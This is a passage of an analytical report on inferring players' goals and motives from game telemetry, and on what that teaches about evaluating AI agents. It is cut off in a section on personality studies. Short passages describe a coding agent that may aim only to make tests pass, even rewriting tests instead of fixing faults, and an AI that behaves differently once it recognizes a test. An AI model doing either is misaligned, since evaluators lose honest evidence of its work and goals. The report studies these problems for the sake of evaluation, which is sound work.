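# Inferring goals from behavior: what player modeling in games teaches about evaluating AI agents

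## What player modeling tries to find out

*Player Modeling*, a 2013 survey chapter by Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, describes player modeling as building computational models of what human players think, feel and do, using data from their interaction with a game. These models can help predict or explain a player's actions and feelings. Their uses for game companies include setting the difficulty, generating levels to a player's taste, interpreting playtests and finding players willing to pay for extras.

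Much of this work models only how players behave. Some of it also tries to infer what they want, which is much harder because nobody can observe that directly.

Player modeling uses telemetry, the automatic record of what a player did, event by event. Drachen, Seif El-Nasr and Canossa (2013) explain in *Game Analytics* that the word more broadly covers any measurement taken at a distance. In a typical game, code in the installed program sends data about the player's actions to a collection server, which stores it for analysis.

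### Ten minutes in a log

Take an invented player, Mara, who spends ten minutes in an online role-playing game. Her telemetry might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | Logs in, in town, at level 14 |
| 01:10 | Sends a chat message to another player, Tomas |
| 01:50 | Accepts a quest: clear the wolves from the north road |
| 02:30 | Leaves town in a group with Tomas |
| 03:45–05:20 | Kills six wolves (20 points each) |
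| 05:50 | Leaves the road and enters a cave that is not part of the quest |
| 07:30 | Opens a chest and takes a silver ring |
| 07:50 | Gives the ring to Tomas |
| 09:40 | Hands in the quest (300 points) and reaches level 15 |
| 10:00 | Logs out |

An analyst would first turn these lines into numbers, which computer scientists call features: wolves killed, messages sent, minutes spent off the road. Some numbers combine others. Mara earned 420 points in ten minutes, or 42 a minute, and points per minute is one of the standard examples that Drachen and colleagues give of a game metric. So far this is bookkeeping, and if the collection works properly there is nothing to dispute. The disputes begin with what the analyst wants to learn from it, which could be any of these:

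- The next action. After the fourth wolf, will Mara attack a fifth?
- Her play style, meaning a recurring pattern in what she does, described without saying why. If other evenings look like this one, she plays in company and wanders off the road.
- Her goal at a given moment, meaning an outcome that she is acting to bring about, such as finishing the quest.
- Her motive, a lasting reason for playing or acting, such as mastery or company.
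- A trait, which is a stable disposition that psychologists measure with a personality questionnaire. Extraversion is the usual example.

The log does not justify inferring one of these from another, though it is an easy mistake to make. At 05:00 an analyst could predict Mara's next action with near certainty without knowing whether she wants the points, the next level or an evening with Tomas. Her goal and her motive can also differ. Suppose she is trying to finish the quest but plays the game only because Tomas does. The quest then explains what she does during the ten minutes, but whether she logs in tomorrow depends on whether he still plays.

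Traits are even less directly visible in the log. Yannakakis and colleagues treat them separately from the rest of player modeling, as player profiling, because personality, like age, doesn't change during play. They also report a caution from earlier attempts to infer personality from play. An introvert may behave in a game as one would expect an extrovert to, so Mara's chat messages are weak evidence about how she behaves at a party.

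What a player doesn't do is also ambiguous. Mara picked no herbs, perhaps because she has no use for them, or perhaps because none grew along her way. Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Asking* that we can't tell a lack of interest from a lack of opportunity if a log records only what players did. Similarly, a player who does very little may be absorbed in thought, or bored and busy with something else.

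Suppose the studio decides Mara is curious, gives her more caves, and finds that she plays longer. This is only weak evidence that she is curious, because Tomas might like caves too. For this reason, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers separate what they observed, what they inferred about the player, and what happened when they changed the game. A change can help even if nobody knows which inferred quality of the player made it help.

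### Three lists of motives

Looking for players' motives is easier with a list of candidates. Three such lists have shaped the field, and their authors compiled them in very different ways.

The oldest of these came out of a debate among the most experienced players of a commercial British MUD (a multi-user dungeon, the text-based ancestor of today's online role-playing games) about what people want from such a game. It ran from November 1989 to May 1990 and filled several hundred bulletin-board postings. About 15 people took a major part, and perhaps 15 more joined in occasionally. Richard Bartle, the game's senior administrator, wrote a summary that grew into a 1996 article, *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades*, which describes four types of player. Achievers pursue points and levels, explorers want to find out how the world works, socializers come for the other people, and killers enjoy imposing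 themselves on others, usually by attacking them. A player's type depends on whether they care more about the world or the other players, and whether they prefer to act on them or interact with them.

Bartle's types differ in their goals, although they are often used to sort behavior. Each type does what the others do, as a means to its own end. An achiever explores to find new treasure, and an explorer collects points when the next area requires them. The log would show the same entry if an achiever entered Mara's cave for the chest, an explorer to see what is in there, a socializer because a friend was going, or a killer to look for a good place for an ambush. Bartle also thought that players drift between types with their mood, though most have a primary one, and that game transcripts are so hard to analyze that a short anonymous questionnaire might work better. The evidence for the typology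 is thin because it comes from some thirty experts and one game, without any measurement.

Nick Yee supplied the measurement. Yee (2006), in *Motivations for Play in Online Games*, wrote 40 questions, drawing on Bartle's types and on earlier surveys of players, and put them to about 3,000 people who played games such as EverQuest and Ultima Online. A principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions which people tend to answer alike, reduced the 40 questions to ten motives. These ten accounted for 60% of the variation in the answers. A second analysis sorted the ten into three groups:

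- Achievement: advancement, interest in the game's mechanics, competition.
- Social: socializing, relationships, teamwork.
- Immersion: discovery, role-playing, customization, escapism.

The three groups barely correlated with one another (below 0.10), so a player who cares a lot about achievement is no less likely to care about socializing. Yee presents this as a correction of Bartle, who supposedly assumed that one motive suppresses the others. They may disagree less than it seems, because Bartle wrote that most players lean at least a little towards all four types.

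One of Yee's results shows how style and motive can differ. Men and women hardly differed in how much they said they enjoyed chatting with and helping other players (a correlation with gender of 0.07), but women scored clearly higher on the wish for close, supportive relationships (0.25). Yee concludes that men socialize just as much as women but look for something different in it, which a count of chat messages would miss. One weakness of the questionnaire is that some of the items Yee published with the study ask what people do, such as how often they role-play their character, rather than why they play or what matters to them. When a motive score includes reports of behavior, its correlation with behavior is weaker evidence that motive and behavior are linked.

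The third list starts from general psychology. Self-determination theory holds that people have three basic needs: competence (to meet challenges and feel effective), autonomy (to act willingly, with a sense of choice) and relatedness (to feel connected with others). In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*, Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006) asked whether these needs explain the appeal of games. They object that lists like Bartle's and Yee's largely reflect the structure and content of existing games. A new kind of game will produce new kinds of player, whereas a theory of motivation should hold across games.

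They ran four studies. In the first, people played Mario 64 for twenty minutes, and in the second and third they played two and four games. In all three, players who felt more competent and autonomous tended to enjoy the game more and to want to play again. The fourth was a survey of an online community of multiplayer gamers, in which each of the three needs independently predicted enjoyment and future play.

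These findings rest heavily on what players reported about themselves. *All BANG, little buck*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, recently compared such reports with automatic records of play. One dataset covered 555 American players for 30 days each, up to August 2025, and the other covered 102,000 sessions by 9,000 players of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning things. Players whose needs were better satisfied did report feeling better. But need satisfaction was only weakly linked, or not linked at all, to whether they played again soon, how long a session lasted, or how quickly they came back. This is a problem for anyone hoping to infer motives from telemetry, though these measures cover only how much people play and when. Choices inside a game, like Mara's gift of the ring, may carry more information, and several groups have tried to predict players' reported motives from logs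 of such choices.

### Models of actions and models of preferences

A player model can predict actions without representing motives. Spronck and den Teuling (2010), in *Player Modeling in Civilization IV*, call the simplest kind an action model. It stores the action a player is most likely to take in a given situation, and programmers usually build it by counting past actions or looking for recurring sequences. This may be enough for a computer opponent that only has to beat the player.

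A preference model describes what the player wants to accomplish or experience. Spronck and den Teuling also include the player's skills. In the narrow sense, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that shows in choices between them. Mara gave the ring away, which is some evidence that she ranked Tomas having it above keeping it, at least for that ring on that evening.

Designers want the preference model for two reasons. First, it explains what a player does, and designers can work with an explanation like "she goes where her friends go" in a way they can't with a table of action frequencies. Second, it can make predictions about situations that have never come up. If the studio adds boats to the game, an action model built on last month's logs has no entry for them. A preference model in which Mara mainly wants company immediately predicts that she will choose the boat with two seats, and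 this prediction is useful even if it turns out to be wrong.

Preferences are hard to infer because, as Spronck and den Teuling write, "actions are clearly measurable, while preferences are not". An analyst who predicts Mara's next action can check the prediction against the next line of the log, but can't look up her preferences there. Lu and colleagues add that the same preferences produce different behavior when the available choices differ, so a record used to support claims about preference has to include the options a player turned down.

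### Policies and reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards and penalties, have more exact versions of these two ideas. A small grid is enough to show them:

```
a   b   c
d   e   f
g   h   i
```

A character starts in square g, and a treasure lies in square c. The character moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and the game ends when it reaches the treasure.

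A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every situation. One policy for this grid is to go up until you reach the top row, then go right. It leads from g through d, a and b to c. The policy covers every square, including those the character never visits, and contains nothing about treasure.

A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. Here it could be +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every move. The route above takes four moves, so its total is 10 − 4 = 6, and no route from g has a higher total. In general, the value of a policy is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (In the grid γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.) An optimal policy maximizes this expected sum.

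If a boulder now blocks square b, the old policy takes the character up to a and then has it push against the boulder forever. The reward function needs no change, and anyone who has it and the new map can work out that the route through d, e and f still earns 6. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from observed behavior. One of its main attractions, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that the reward function carries over to a changed environment, while even a slight change can make a learned policy useless. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the same point in 2000, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

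All of this assumes that the reward function is right. A character that wanted to stand in the top right corner and didn't care about treasure would have taken the same four steps. The two characters would behave differently only if someone moved the treasure.

### The same problem with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Someone evaluating an agent faces much the same problem as Mara's analyst. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The log shows that the agent read the error report, opened the file of automatic tests, rewrote a function, ran the tests and reported success. It may have been trying to make the program work, or only to make the tests pass. Both goals lead to the same actions unless the tests miss a fault. Before the agent meets such tests in real use, the evaluator would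 like to know which goal it had. An action model fitted to past logs doesn't help much with this, for the same reason it didn't help much with boats.

The lists of player motives came from people talking about why they play or from theories of human needs, so there is no particular reason to expect AI agents to divide into achievers and socializers. "Goal" can still mean an outcome that the agent acts to bring about, without any claim about what the agent feels. The evaluator's job is also harder than it would be with an ordinary game character. Yannakakis and colleagues remark that developers in principle don't need to model a scripted character, because they have its code, which is already a perfect model. Developers train a language model rather than writing its preferences line by line, so they can't look those preferences up in the code.

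These difficulties determine the order of this report. It begins with how games record play and how analysts sort the records into styles, then covers attempts to predict the motives and personality that players report. Because self-reports are an unreliable standard, it next covers trials of the methods on artificial players whose preferences researchers know. It then turns to methods that infer a goal from a model of how the player decides, the limits on what any amount of behavior can establish, and tests designed so that competing goals lead to different choices. A player or an AI model that recognizes such a test may behave differently in it. The report then uses this material to judge experiments that infer goals from the behavior of AI agents, plan a test of a single agent, and assess how much the evidence supports.

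## Recording play and sorting it into styles

A studio can't log everything, so it has to choose what to record. Tomb Raider: Underworld is a 2008 adventure game in which the player climbs through ruins, solves puzzles and fights animals and mercenaries. Its publisher's software tracked several hundred variables. *Patterns of Play* (Canossa and Drachen, 2009) describes a way to choose such variables. The design team lists the game's mechanics, the things a player can do, such as jumping or shooting, and finds measurements for each. For shooting, these might be accuracy, choice of weapon and how long the player carries it. The team then weighs how relevant each measurement is, how well it describes what players do, whether the designers care about it, and what resources it takes to collect.

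Some behavior takes several measurements to detect. A log has no entry for "avoided a fight", so the analyst must infer it from shots fired, deaths caused by enemies and the player's path. The path has to be logged during play because analysts can't recover it later.

### From events to features

The simplest features are totals, like Mara's six wolves, and rates, like her 42 points a minute. Other features describe sequences, such as how often a player returns to the same fight right after dying.

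Totals don't show the order of events. Suppose one player loses to a monster five times and then wins, while another wins and then loses five times trying to win faster. Both have five losses and one win. *Integrating Telemetry with Player Motivation Models* (Voitovich, 2026), a theoretical paper, recommends keeping the order and also recording the context, such as whether a fight was part of the tutorial or optional.

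Dividing by time often isn't enough. Say a studio wants to know which players are merciful. Ana spares 8 of the 10 enemies she meets, and Ben spares 8 of 80. Their totals are the same and their habits are opposite, which shows only when the analyst divides by the number of opportunities:

rate = times the player did it ÷ times the player could have done it

Ana's rate is 80% and Ben's is 10%, but Ana's is much less certain because it comes from only ten encounters. If we treat the encounters as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% for Ana and from 5% to 19% for Ben. We can learn almost nothing from a rate of 100% if the player has met only one enemy and spared it.

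Deciding what counts as an opportunity is harder than doing the division. Suppose 70 of Ben's 80 enemies attacked him in locked rooms that he could leave only by killing them. In that case, he had ten real choices and spared eight, just like Ana. To make this correction, the analyst needs to know the game well and have a log of which doors were locked.

### How playtime takes over

Most grouping methods treat players as points in space, with one dimension per feature, and put nearby points together. The usual distance between two players is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Add a third player, Cem, and one more feature:

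| Player | Minutes played | Enemies spared |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 600 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 620 | 0.10 |
| Cem | 3,000 | 0.80 |

The distance from Ana to Ben is about 20, and from Ana to Cem 2,400. Ana ends up grouped with Ben, her opposite in the habit the studio cares about, because minutes have larger values than shares and so affect the distance more.

The standard remedy is to rescale every feature, for instance so that each runs from 0 to 1. This step, called normalization, is a key topic in Bauckhage, Drachen and Sifa's (2014) tutorial on grouping players. Here it makes both distances almost exactly 1, so Ana is now as close to Cem as to Ben. But the analyst might also add four totals that grow in step with playtime, such as coins collected and doors opened. Playtime would then in effect be counted five times, so even after rescaling, Ana's distance to Cem would rise to √5, or about 2.2,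 while her distance to Ben would stay near 1.

Something like this may have happened with the shooter Battlefield: Bad Company 2. Drachen, Thurau and colleagues (2013), in *Game Data Mining*, describe a grouping of 10,000 of its players based on features that included total playtime, total score and rounds played. One group, the "Veterans", had played a lot and ranked first or second on every measure. Another, the "Target dummies", had played little and ranked last or nearly last on almost everything. The groups also differed in rates such as points per minute, so playtime doesn't explain all the differences, but they could partly be the same kind of player at different stages.

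Harpstead, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *What Drives People*, were more careful with 1.2 million players of the racing game Forza Motorsport 5. They grouped players by the share of their races in each game mode and left out the number of cars owned, because anyone who plays more necessarily buys more cars. Even so, the amount of play probably still affected the groups. The largest of the ten, with 38% of the players, raced almost entirely in career mode and had the fewest races on average. The game leads every newcomer through ten career races before letting them try other modes, so anyone who quit during those ten would look like a devoted career player. Counting only the races after the tenth would be fairer.

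### Three ways to form groups

K-means is the most common method. It works like this:

1. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k starting centers, often at random.
2. The program assigns each player to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average of the players assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

For example, k-means might sort five players who spare 5%, 10%, 15%, 80% and 90% of their enemies into two groups, starting with centers at 5 and 10. In the first round, only the first player is closest to the center at 5. The other four average 48.75, so the second center moves there. The players at 10 and 15 are now closer to the first center, so they switch groups, and the centers settle at 10 and 85. These groups are sensible, but k-means would have returned two groups even if the players had formed one smooth spread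 with no gap. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, k, and different starting centers can lead to different groups.

A self-organizing map starts from a grid of points, each holding a made-up player with a random value for every feature. For each real player, the program finds the point with the closest values, then moves the values of that point and its neighbors on the grid closer to the player's. It repeats this many times, shrinking the neighborhood as it goes. Eventually neighboring points hold similar values, so similar players land close together. The analyst then plots how much each point differs from its neighbors as a landscape, with valleys where players are similar and ridges where they differ. The analyst still has to decide which ridges are high enough to count as borders between styles.

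Archetypal analysis describes players by extremes instead of averages. The program searches for a few extreme profiles, w₁ to wₖ, at the outer edge of the data, and describes each player x as a mixture of them:

x ≈ h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₖwₖ

The weights h are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a player might be 70% fighter and 30% explorer. To minimize the squared error, the program usually alternates between improving the weights and improving the profiles. The analyst again chooses k, and must also decide how to handle players who are mixtures and whether an extreme profile reflects a real way of playing or a fault in the log.

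Extreme profiles are easier to name than average ones, which often look too much alike, but the extremes may describe few players. In the Battlefield data, k-means and a fast variant of archetypal analysis each produced seven groups, with somewhat different profiles. Three of the archetypal groups that Drachen and colleagues list each held between 1% and 4% of players.

Analysts can also use a neural network for part of the feature design. In *A Reusable Methodology for Player Clustering Using Wasserstein Autoencoders*, Tan and Katchabaw used a recurrent autoencoder. This network reads a sequence step by step, compresses it into a short list of numbers and learns by trying to rebuild the sequence from that list. Tan and Katchabaw then grouped the lists with k-means and archetypal analysis. This method can preserve the order of events, which totals lose. But the numbers have no labels, so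 when two players have similar lists, it takes extra work to find out whether they share a habit or just play equally long sessions.

### Four groups in Tomb Raider

Drachen, Canossa and Yannakakis (2009) published the best-known application of self-organizing maps to players, *Player Modeling using Self-Organization in Tomb Raider*. They had records of 25,240 people who played Underworld in November 2008, and used the 1,365 who had finished it. They described each player with six numbers: completion time, total deaths, requests for help with puzzles, and the percentages of deaths caused by enemies, by falling and by hazards such as fire or drowning. Completion times ranged from under three hours to almost 29, and total deaths from 16 to 458.

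The researchers trained a map of 5,000 points twenty times and kept the version with the smallest error. They identified four groups on it:

| Group | Players | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 122 | Died rarely, mostly from hazards; finished very fast |
| Solvers | 270 | Died often, mostly by falling; finished slowly; hardly asked for help |
| Pacifists | 641 | Died mainly from enemies; finished faster than average; asked for little help |
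| Runners | 245 | Died often, from enemies and hazards; finished very fast; varied widely in asking for help |

The other 87 players lay on the borders and got no group.

Drachen and colleagues suggest that studios use such groups to check whether people play as the designers intended. They don't report which of the four groups the designers had expected, and Canossa and Drachen explain that they couldn't disclose the game's design process. The study does show that players can get through even a fairly linear game in different ways.

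The Forza study has a clearer example of a group that needed explaining. About 3% of players spread their races over many modes and seemed to have no main interest. The designers suggested that they were "hot lappers", who chase the best lap times on the leaderboards and use other modes to practice. Harpstead and colleagues found support for this idea. Within the group, faster players raced more, but winning medals had almost no relation to how much people raced. On its own, the link with speed would be a poor test, because people who race more also get faster.

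*Predicting Player Behavior in Tomb Raider* (Mahlmann, Drachen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether early play could show who would give up. The study used players who had completed at least the first level of Tomb Raider: Underworld, 6,430 of them after data cleaning, and predicted the last level each would complete. The frequency baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, was 39.8%; here that answer was "stops after level 1". With 30 features from the first level, the best methods reached about 48%.

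For players who also finished level 2, features from both levels gave about 77% accuracy, against a baseline that the paper puts at 50% in one place and 45.3% in another. Rewards collected in level 2 and time spent in one room together predicted nearly as well as all 55 features. The analyst can predict fairly well who will quit soon, but can't tell from these two features whether those players were bored, stuck or short of time. Predictions of how long finishers would take were much weaker, with errors 82% as large as those from always guessing the average.

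### Why a group is not a motive

The group names go beyond what the data support. "Pacifist" suggests a player who dislikes fighting, but none of the six features records whether a player fired a shot or spared anyone. A player who loves fighting but is bad at it would also die mainly from enemies. A player who is good at jumping might too, because the percentages of deaths from the three causes add up to 100, so fewer falls leave a larger share for the other two. Deaths per fight would have been a better measure.

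Researchers can just as easily add explanations to their descriptions of play. Canossa and Drachen write that the Runners generally asked for a great deal of help, and that this suggests a lack of interest or skill in puzzles. But the original study found that the Runners' requests covered most of the range. Elsewhere, Canossa and Drachen sketch an imaginary type, the "Athlete", who fights badly and rarely dies from a bad jump. They add that Athletes enjoy exploring, although the metrics don't measure enjoyment. They do acknowledge that metrics show what players do and not necessarily why.

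Harpstead and colleagues assume outright that people in different groups play for different reasons. That may often be true, but grouping players can't show it. As with Mara's cave, people can do the same thing for different reasons, and two people who both play for company could land in different groups because their friends like different modes. To connect a group with a motive, researchers need evidence from outside the log, as with the four play styles in the online shooter The Division, which the next section discusses.

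### Are the groups stable?

Before interpreting a group, an analyst should check that it can be reproduced. One test is to split the players into two halves, form groups in each half separately, and use both sets of groups to classify a third set of players. Group numbers are arbitrary, so the analyst compares the two classifications by counting the pairs of players on which they agree, meaning that both put the two players together or both keep them apart. For example, if one classification puts A with B and C with D, and the other puts A, B and C together and leaves D alone, they agree on three of the six pairs. The adjusted Rand index, a common score for this comparison, corrects for agreement that arises by chance.

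The Tomb Raider study did only part of this. K-means suggested three or four groups. Ward's method, which merges the most similar groups until the remaining groups differ by more than a chosen threshold, gave three groups for thresholds from 4.72 to 6.56 and four only from 4.25 to 4.72. Three groups were the more stable result by that measure. Drachen and colleagues note that these checks don't show whether the same players end up together.

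A different sample could well have changed the results. Enemies caused 28.9% of deaths among the finishers, but Mahlmann and colleagues found about 8% in the later sample, which included people who gave up early. Enemies matter most in levels 5 and 6, which many players in that later sample never reached. A "Pacifist" group formed from all players might therefore consist largely of people who got far enough to meet dangerous enemies.

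The analyst can also test the groups by classifying the same players before and after a patch and seeing who changes group, though if the patch adds boats, some of the old features may no longer describe the game. *A Survey and Analysis of Techniques for Player Behavior Prediction* (Harrison, Ware and colleagues, 2014) lists the ability to cope with new content among the main requirements for models of online games. Another useful test is to remove or replace one feature at a time. If the Pacifists vanish when deaths per fight replaces the share of deaths, the group depended on that choice of feature. Passing all these tests would still not establish the players' motive, since a game that pushes everyone through ten career races will produce a very stable group of career racers.

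### Sorting the transcripts of AI agents

An evaluator can sort thousands of transcripts, the records of what AI agents read, wrote and ran, in much the same way, and will meet the same problems. For example, if the evaluator counts how often the agent that repairs programs rewrites a test instead of fixing the fault, the count has to exclude runs in which the agent was not allowed to change the tests. Transcript length corresponds to playtime. Hard tasks take more steps, so grouping transcripts by total commands may separate hard tasks from easy ones and reveal little about the agent's habits.

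Transcripts can also end up grouped by subject instead of style. If a language model turns each transcript into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, transcripts on the same subject will tend to get similar numbers. Repairs to web servers may then form one group and repairs to spreadsheets another, regardless of how the agent behaved. Comparing runs of the same task avoids most of this problem.

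Evaluators have an advantage over game studios here because they can give one agent the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, whereas a studio can't have Mara repeat her evening that way. They can also repeat the grouping with new tasks or with the next version of the model, which is the equivalent of a game patch. If the agent edits a test in 40 of the 100 runs, and those runs form a clear and stable group, the evaluator still needs to read the tests. If some of them were wrong, an agent that wanted a working program would also have edited them.

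## Predicting reported motives and personality from play

The evidence from outside the log is usually a questionnaire about players' motives or personality. Researchers then use supervised learning to predict the answers from telemetry. They fit a rule that links many players' features to their answers, then test it on players whose answers weren't used to fit it. The test needs new players because a flexible rule can fit any answers it was trained on, even random ones.

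Researchers with only a few hundred players often use ten-fold cross-validation. They split the players into ten parts, called folds, then train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested on every fold once. The average of the ten accuracies estimates how well the method would do on similar new players.

### Motives in The Division

The Division is an online shooter and role-playing game. In *Your Gameplay Says It All*, Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019) tried to predict what its players would report about their motivation. They started with 443 players and kept 298 after removing missing values, corrupted entries and outliers, partly because the logging service had inflated some playtimes.

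Each player had 30 features. Of these, 26 were totals and measures of progress, such as playtime, missions finished, quality of equipment, and time in the Dark Zone, where players can attack and rob each other. The other four recorded which of four play styles the player belonged to. Analysts had formed these styles by k-means clustering: Adventurers play missions alone, Elites have the best equipment, All-Rounders cooperate, and Dark Zone players compete.

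The answers came from a 24-item questionnaire with five-point scales, developed at the Ubisoft studio that made the game. It has 21 items on the three needs of self-determination theory (competence, autonomy and relatedness) and three on presence, the feeling of being inside the game's world.

Melhart and colleagues didn't try to predict anyone's score. They predicted which of two players had the higher score, an approach called preference learning. If player i scored higher than player j, the pair yields two training examples:

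(xᵢ − xⱼ, +1) and (xⱼ − xᵢ, −1)

Here x is a player's list of features. Take Ana, Ben and Cem from the last section, with minutes played and the share of enemies spared as their features, and suppose they scored 4.2, 3.1 and 4.0 for competence:

| Pair | Difference in features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana − Ben | (−20, +0.70) | +1 |
| Ben − Ana | (+20, −0.70) | −1 |
| Cem − Ben | (+2,380, +0.70) | +1 |
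| Ben − Cem | (−2,380, −0.70) | −1 |

Ana and Cem yield no examples, because their scores differ by only 5% and the study dropped pairs that differed by 10% or less. A support vector machine then finds the boundary that separates the +1 examples from the −1 examples with the widest possible margin. The linear version learns a weight for each feature and predicts that i outscores j if the weighted sum of the differences is positive. The nonlinear version can learn a curved boundary. Since every pair appears in both directions, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

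These were the average accuracies across the four scales:

| Features | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Four play styles | about 57% | about 57% |
| 26 game metrics | 74.3% | 79.3% |
| All 30 | 75% | 79.9% |

Play styles predicted motivation poorly, which supports the earlier doubts about inferring motives from groups. Two players with the same style have identical inputs, so the program can only guess between them. With four equally large groups, this would happen in a quarter of all pairs and limit accuracy to 87.5%, so it explains only a small part of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall must come from people with the same style reporting different levels of motivation, or people with different styles reporting similar ones.

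### Where the 94% comes from

The study's accuracy averages about 80% across test folds, which is a better guide to how the method would do on new players than the 92% to 94% in the abstract. Those higher figures come from the best folds, but the abstract presents them as the accuracy on unseen players and describes it as near certainty. The description of a later conference talk, Canossa's *What Makes Us Tick* (2020), gives 93% to 97% for the same method.

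The best of ten folds will look good by luck alone. If the accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of ten will average about 92% and the worst about 68%. A standard deviation of about that size is unsurprising when each test fold contains only 30 people.

The number of pairs makes the study look larger than it is. For competence, the average fold had about 44,000 training pairs and 536 test pairs. The training pairs come from about 268 players, who can form 268 × 267 = 71,556 ordered pairs before the threshold removes the close ones. The 536 test pairs are 268 comparisons among about 30 people, each counted in both directions. These comparisons aren't independent, because if the program misjudges Ana, it will probably get many of her comparisons wrong. Comparing the same people again doesn't tell us about new people, although Melhart and colleagues present getting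 a large dataset from a small sample as an advantage. They did avoid a worse mistake by splitting the players before forming the pairs, so that nobody appeared in both training and testing.

Even the 80% is probably a little high. The 10% threshold also removed close pairs from the test folds, and those are the hardest to predict. The researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for the nonlinear version and reported the best, but they didn't describe any separate data for choosing among them. If they chose the settings on the same folds they tested on, some of the accuracy is due to luck.

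Getting 80% of the clearer pairs right would still be a strong result. If scores and predictions both follow bell curves, it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between them, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. So the study supports the claim that totals of play in The Division help predict which players report more competence, autonomy, relatedness or presence.

It doesn't show that motives produced the play, because players took the only survey in 2018, after up to two years of recorded play. Someone who has put 500 hours into a game may feel competent because of those hours. The players the model ranked highest for competence had played more and finished more, and Melhart and colleagues note that general playtime was among the features that most separated the top ten players from the bottom ten. They don't report results for a model given only playtime, which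 would have been a useful comparison.

The questionnaire also measures feelings, such as competence, which are slightly different from motives. Mara could feel very competent in a game and still log in only because Tomas does.

Comparing players in pairs doesn't remove differences in how they use the rating scale, although Melhart and colleagues suggest that it does. Pairwise comparison avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. But if Ana gives high marks to everything, she will still rank above Ben, just as she would if their scores were averaged. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier answers would help, and the paper proposes something similar for future work.

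A later study of the game's sequel shows a similar gap between average and best results. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes how researchers in 2023 recorded 20 players of The Division 2 and classified ten-second stretches of play as high or low in engagement, leaving out stretches close to each player's average. The final classifier averaged 72% and reached 87.7% on its best fold. The same survey describes a 2026 test of three vision–language models, which take both images and text, on footage from nine shooters. When given no examples, the models often failed to beat the frequency baseline at predicting engagement.

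### Personality and the 1,375 tests

Other researchers have tried to predict personality, which psychologists usually describe with five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and other negative emotions). *Games as Personality Profiling Tools* (2011), by Giel van Lankveld and three colleagues, describes an early attempt. In the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights, they built a short adventure about a poisoned village, which 44 people played for up to an hour. Half of the players filled in a standard personality questionnaire before playing and half after.

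The game recorded 275 variables. Most counted how often a player picked a certain line of dialogue or crossed a certain spot, and 49 were sums of the others. The researchers correlated every variable with every trait, found 189 significant correlations, and concluded that a game can produce an adequate personality profile.

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. With 275 × 5 = 1,375 tests, we would expect about 69 (1,375 × 0.05) to be significant even if personality had nothing to do with play.

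The threshold used to count the 189 correlations was looser than it seems. With 44 people, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.30 in either direction to pass the 5% level. The researchers counted correlations down to 0.25, the threshold for a one-sided test, in which the researcher predicts in advance whether the link will be positive or negative. But they counted correlations in both directions, so each had a 5% probability of passing by chance in each direction, or 10% in total. At that rate, the expected number of false findings is about 137, compared with the 189 counted.

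The excess also comes from a single trait, openness, which accounts for 101 of the 189 correlations. The other four traits have 88 between them, fewer than the 110 we would expect by chance.

Even the 101 correlations may reflect a single difference in playing time. The more open players spent less time in the game and, as the researchers point out, had less opportunity to raise any of the counts, which could produce dozens of negative correlations. Related counts also affect how false findings occur. The expected number is the same whether or not the variables are related, but when they are, one unlucky sample can produce a hundred false findings at once.

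There are standard ways to deal with this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving about 0.000036 here. With 44 people, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to pass, and the strongest one in the study was 0.55. That is too strict when many variables overlap. A better method is to shuffle the questionnaires:

1. The analyst assigns each player's personality scores to a random other player.
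2. The program recalculates all 1,375 correlations and counts the significant ones.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. The analyst checks how often the shuffled data produce 189 or more.

Shuffling breaks any link between personality and play but leaves the relations among the game variables intact, so the clumps appear in the shuffled data too. If a fifth of the shuffles produced a count of 189 or more, the original count would be unremarkable.

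The result is nevertheless still cited. *MentalGame* (2026), a paper on using games to match software developers with jobs, lists a study with 44 players and 275 variables as evidence of a direct relationship between play and questionnaire results.

### Small samples and small effects

*Player Profiling with Fallout 3* (Spronck, Balemans and van Lankveld, 2012) tried the same approach with a commercial game. Its 36 students played the opening scenes, from the hero's birth to an aptitude test at 16. The largest study, *PsyOps* (Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues, 2013), recruited 13,376 players of the online shooter Battlefield 3 and analyzed 6,373 of them. Its 173 variables described how people played, including their scores, weapons and vehicles.

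| Game | People analyzed | Tests | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neverwinter Nights | 44 | 1,375 | 189 | about 137 |
| Fallout 3 | 36 | 960 | 101 | about 96 |
| Battlefield 3 | 6,373 | 865 | 311 | about 43 |

(The chance figure for Fallout 3 allows for one-sided tests counted in both directions, as in Neverwinter Nights. The figure for Battlefield 3 assumes ordinary two-sided tests.)

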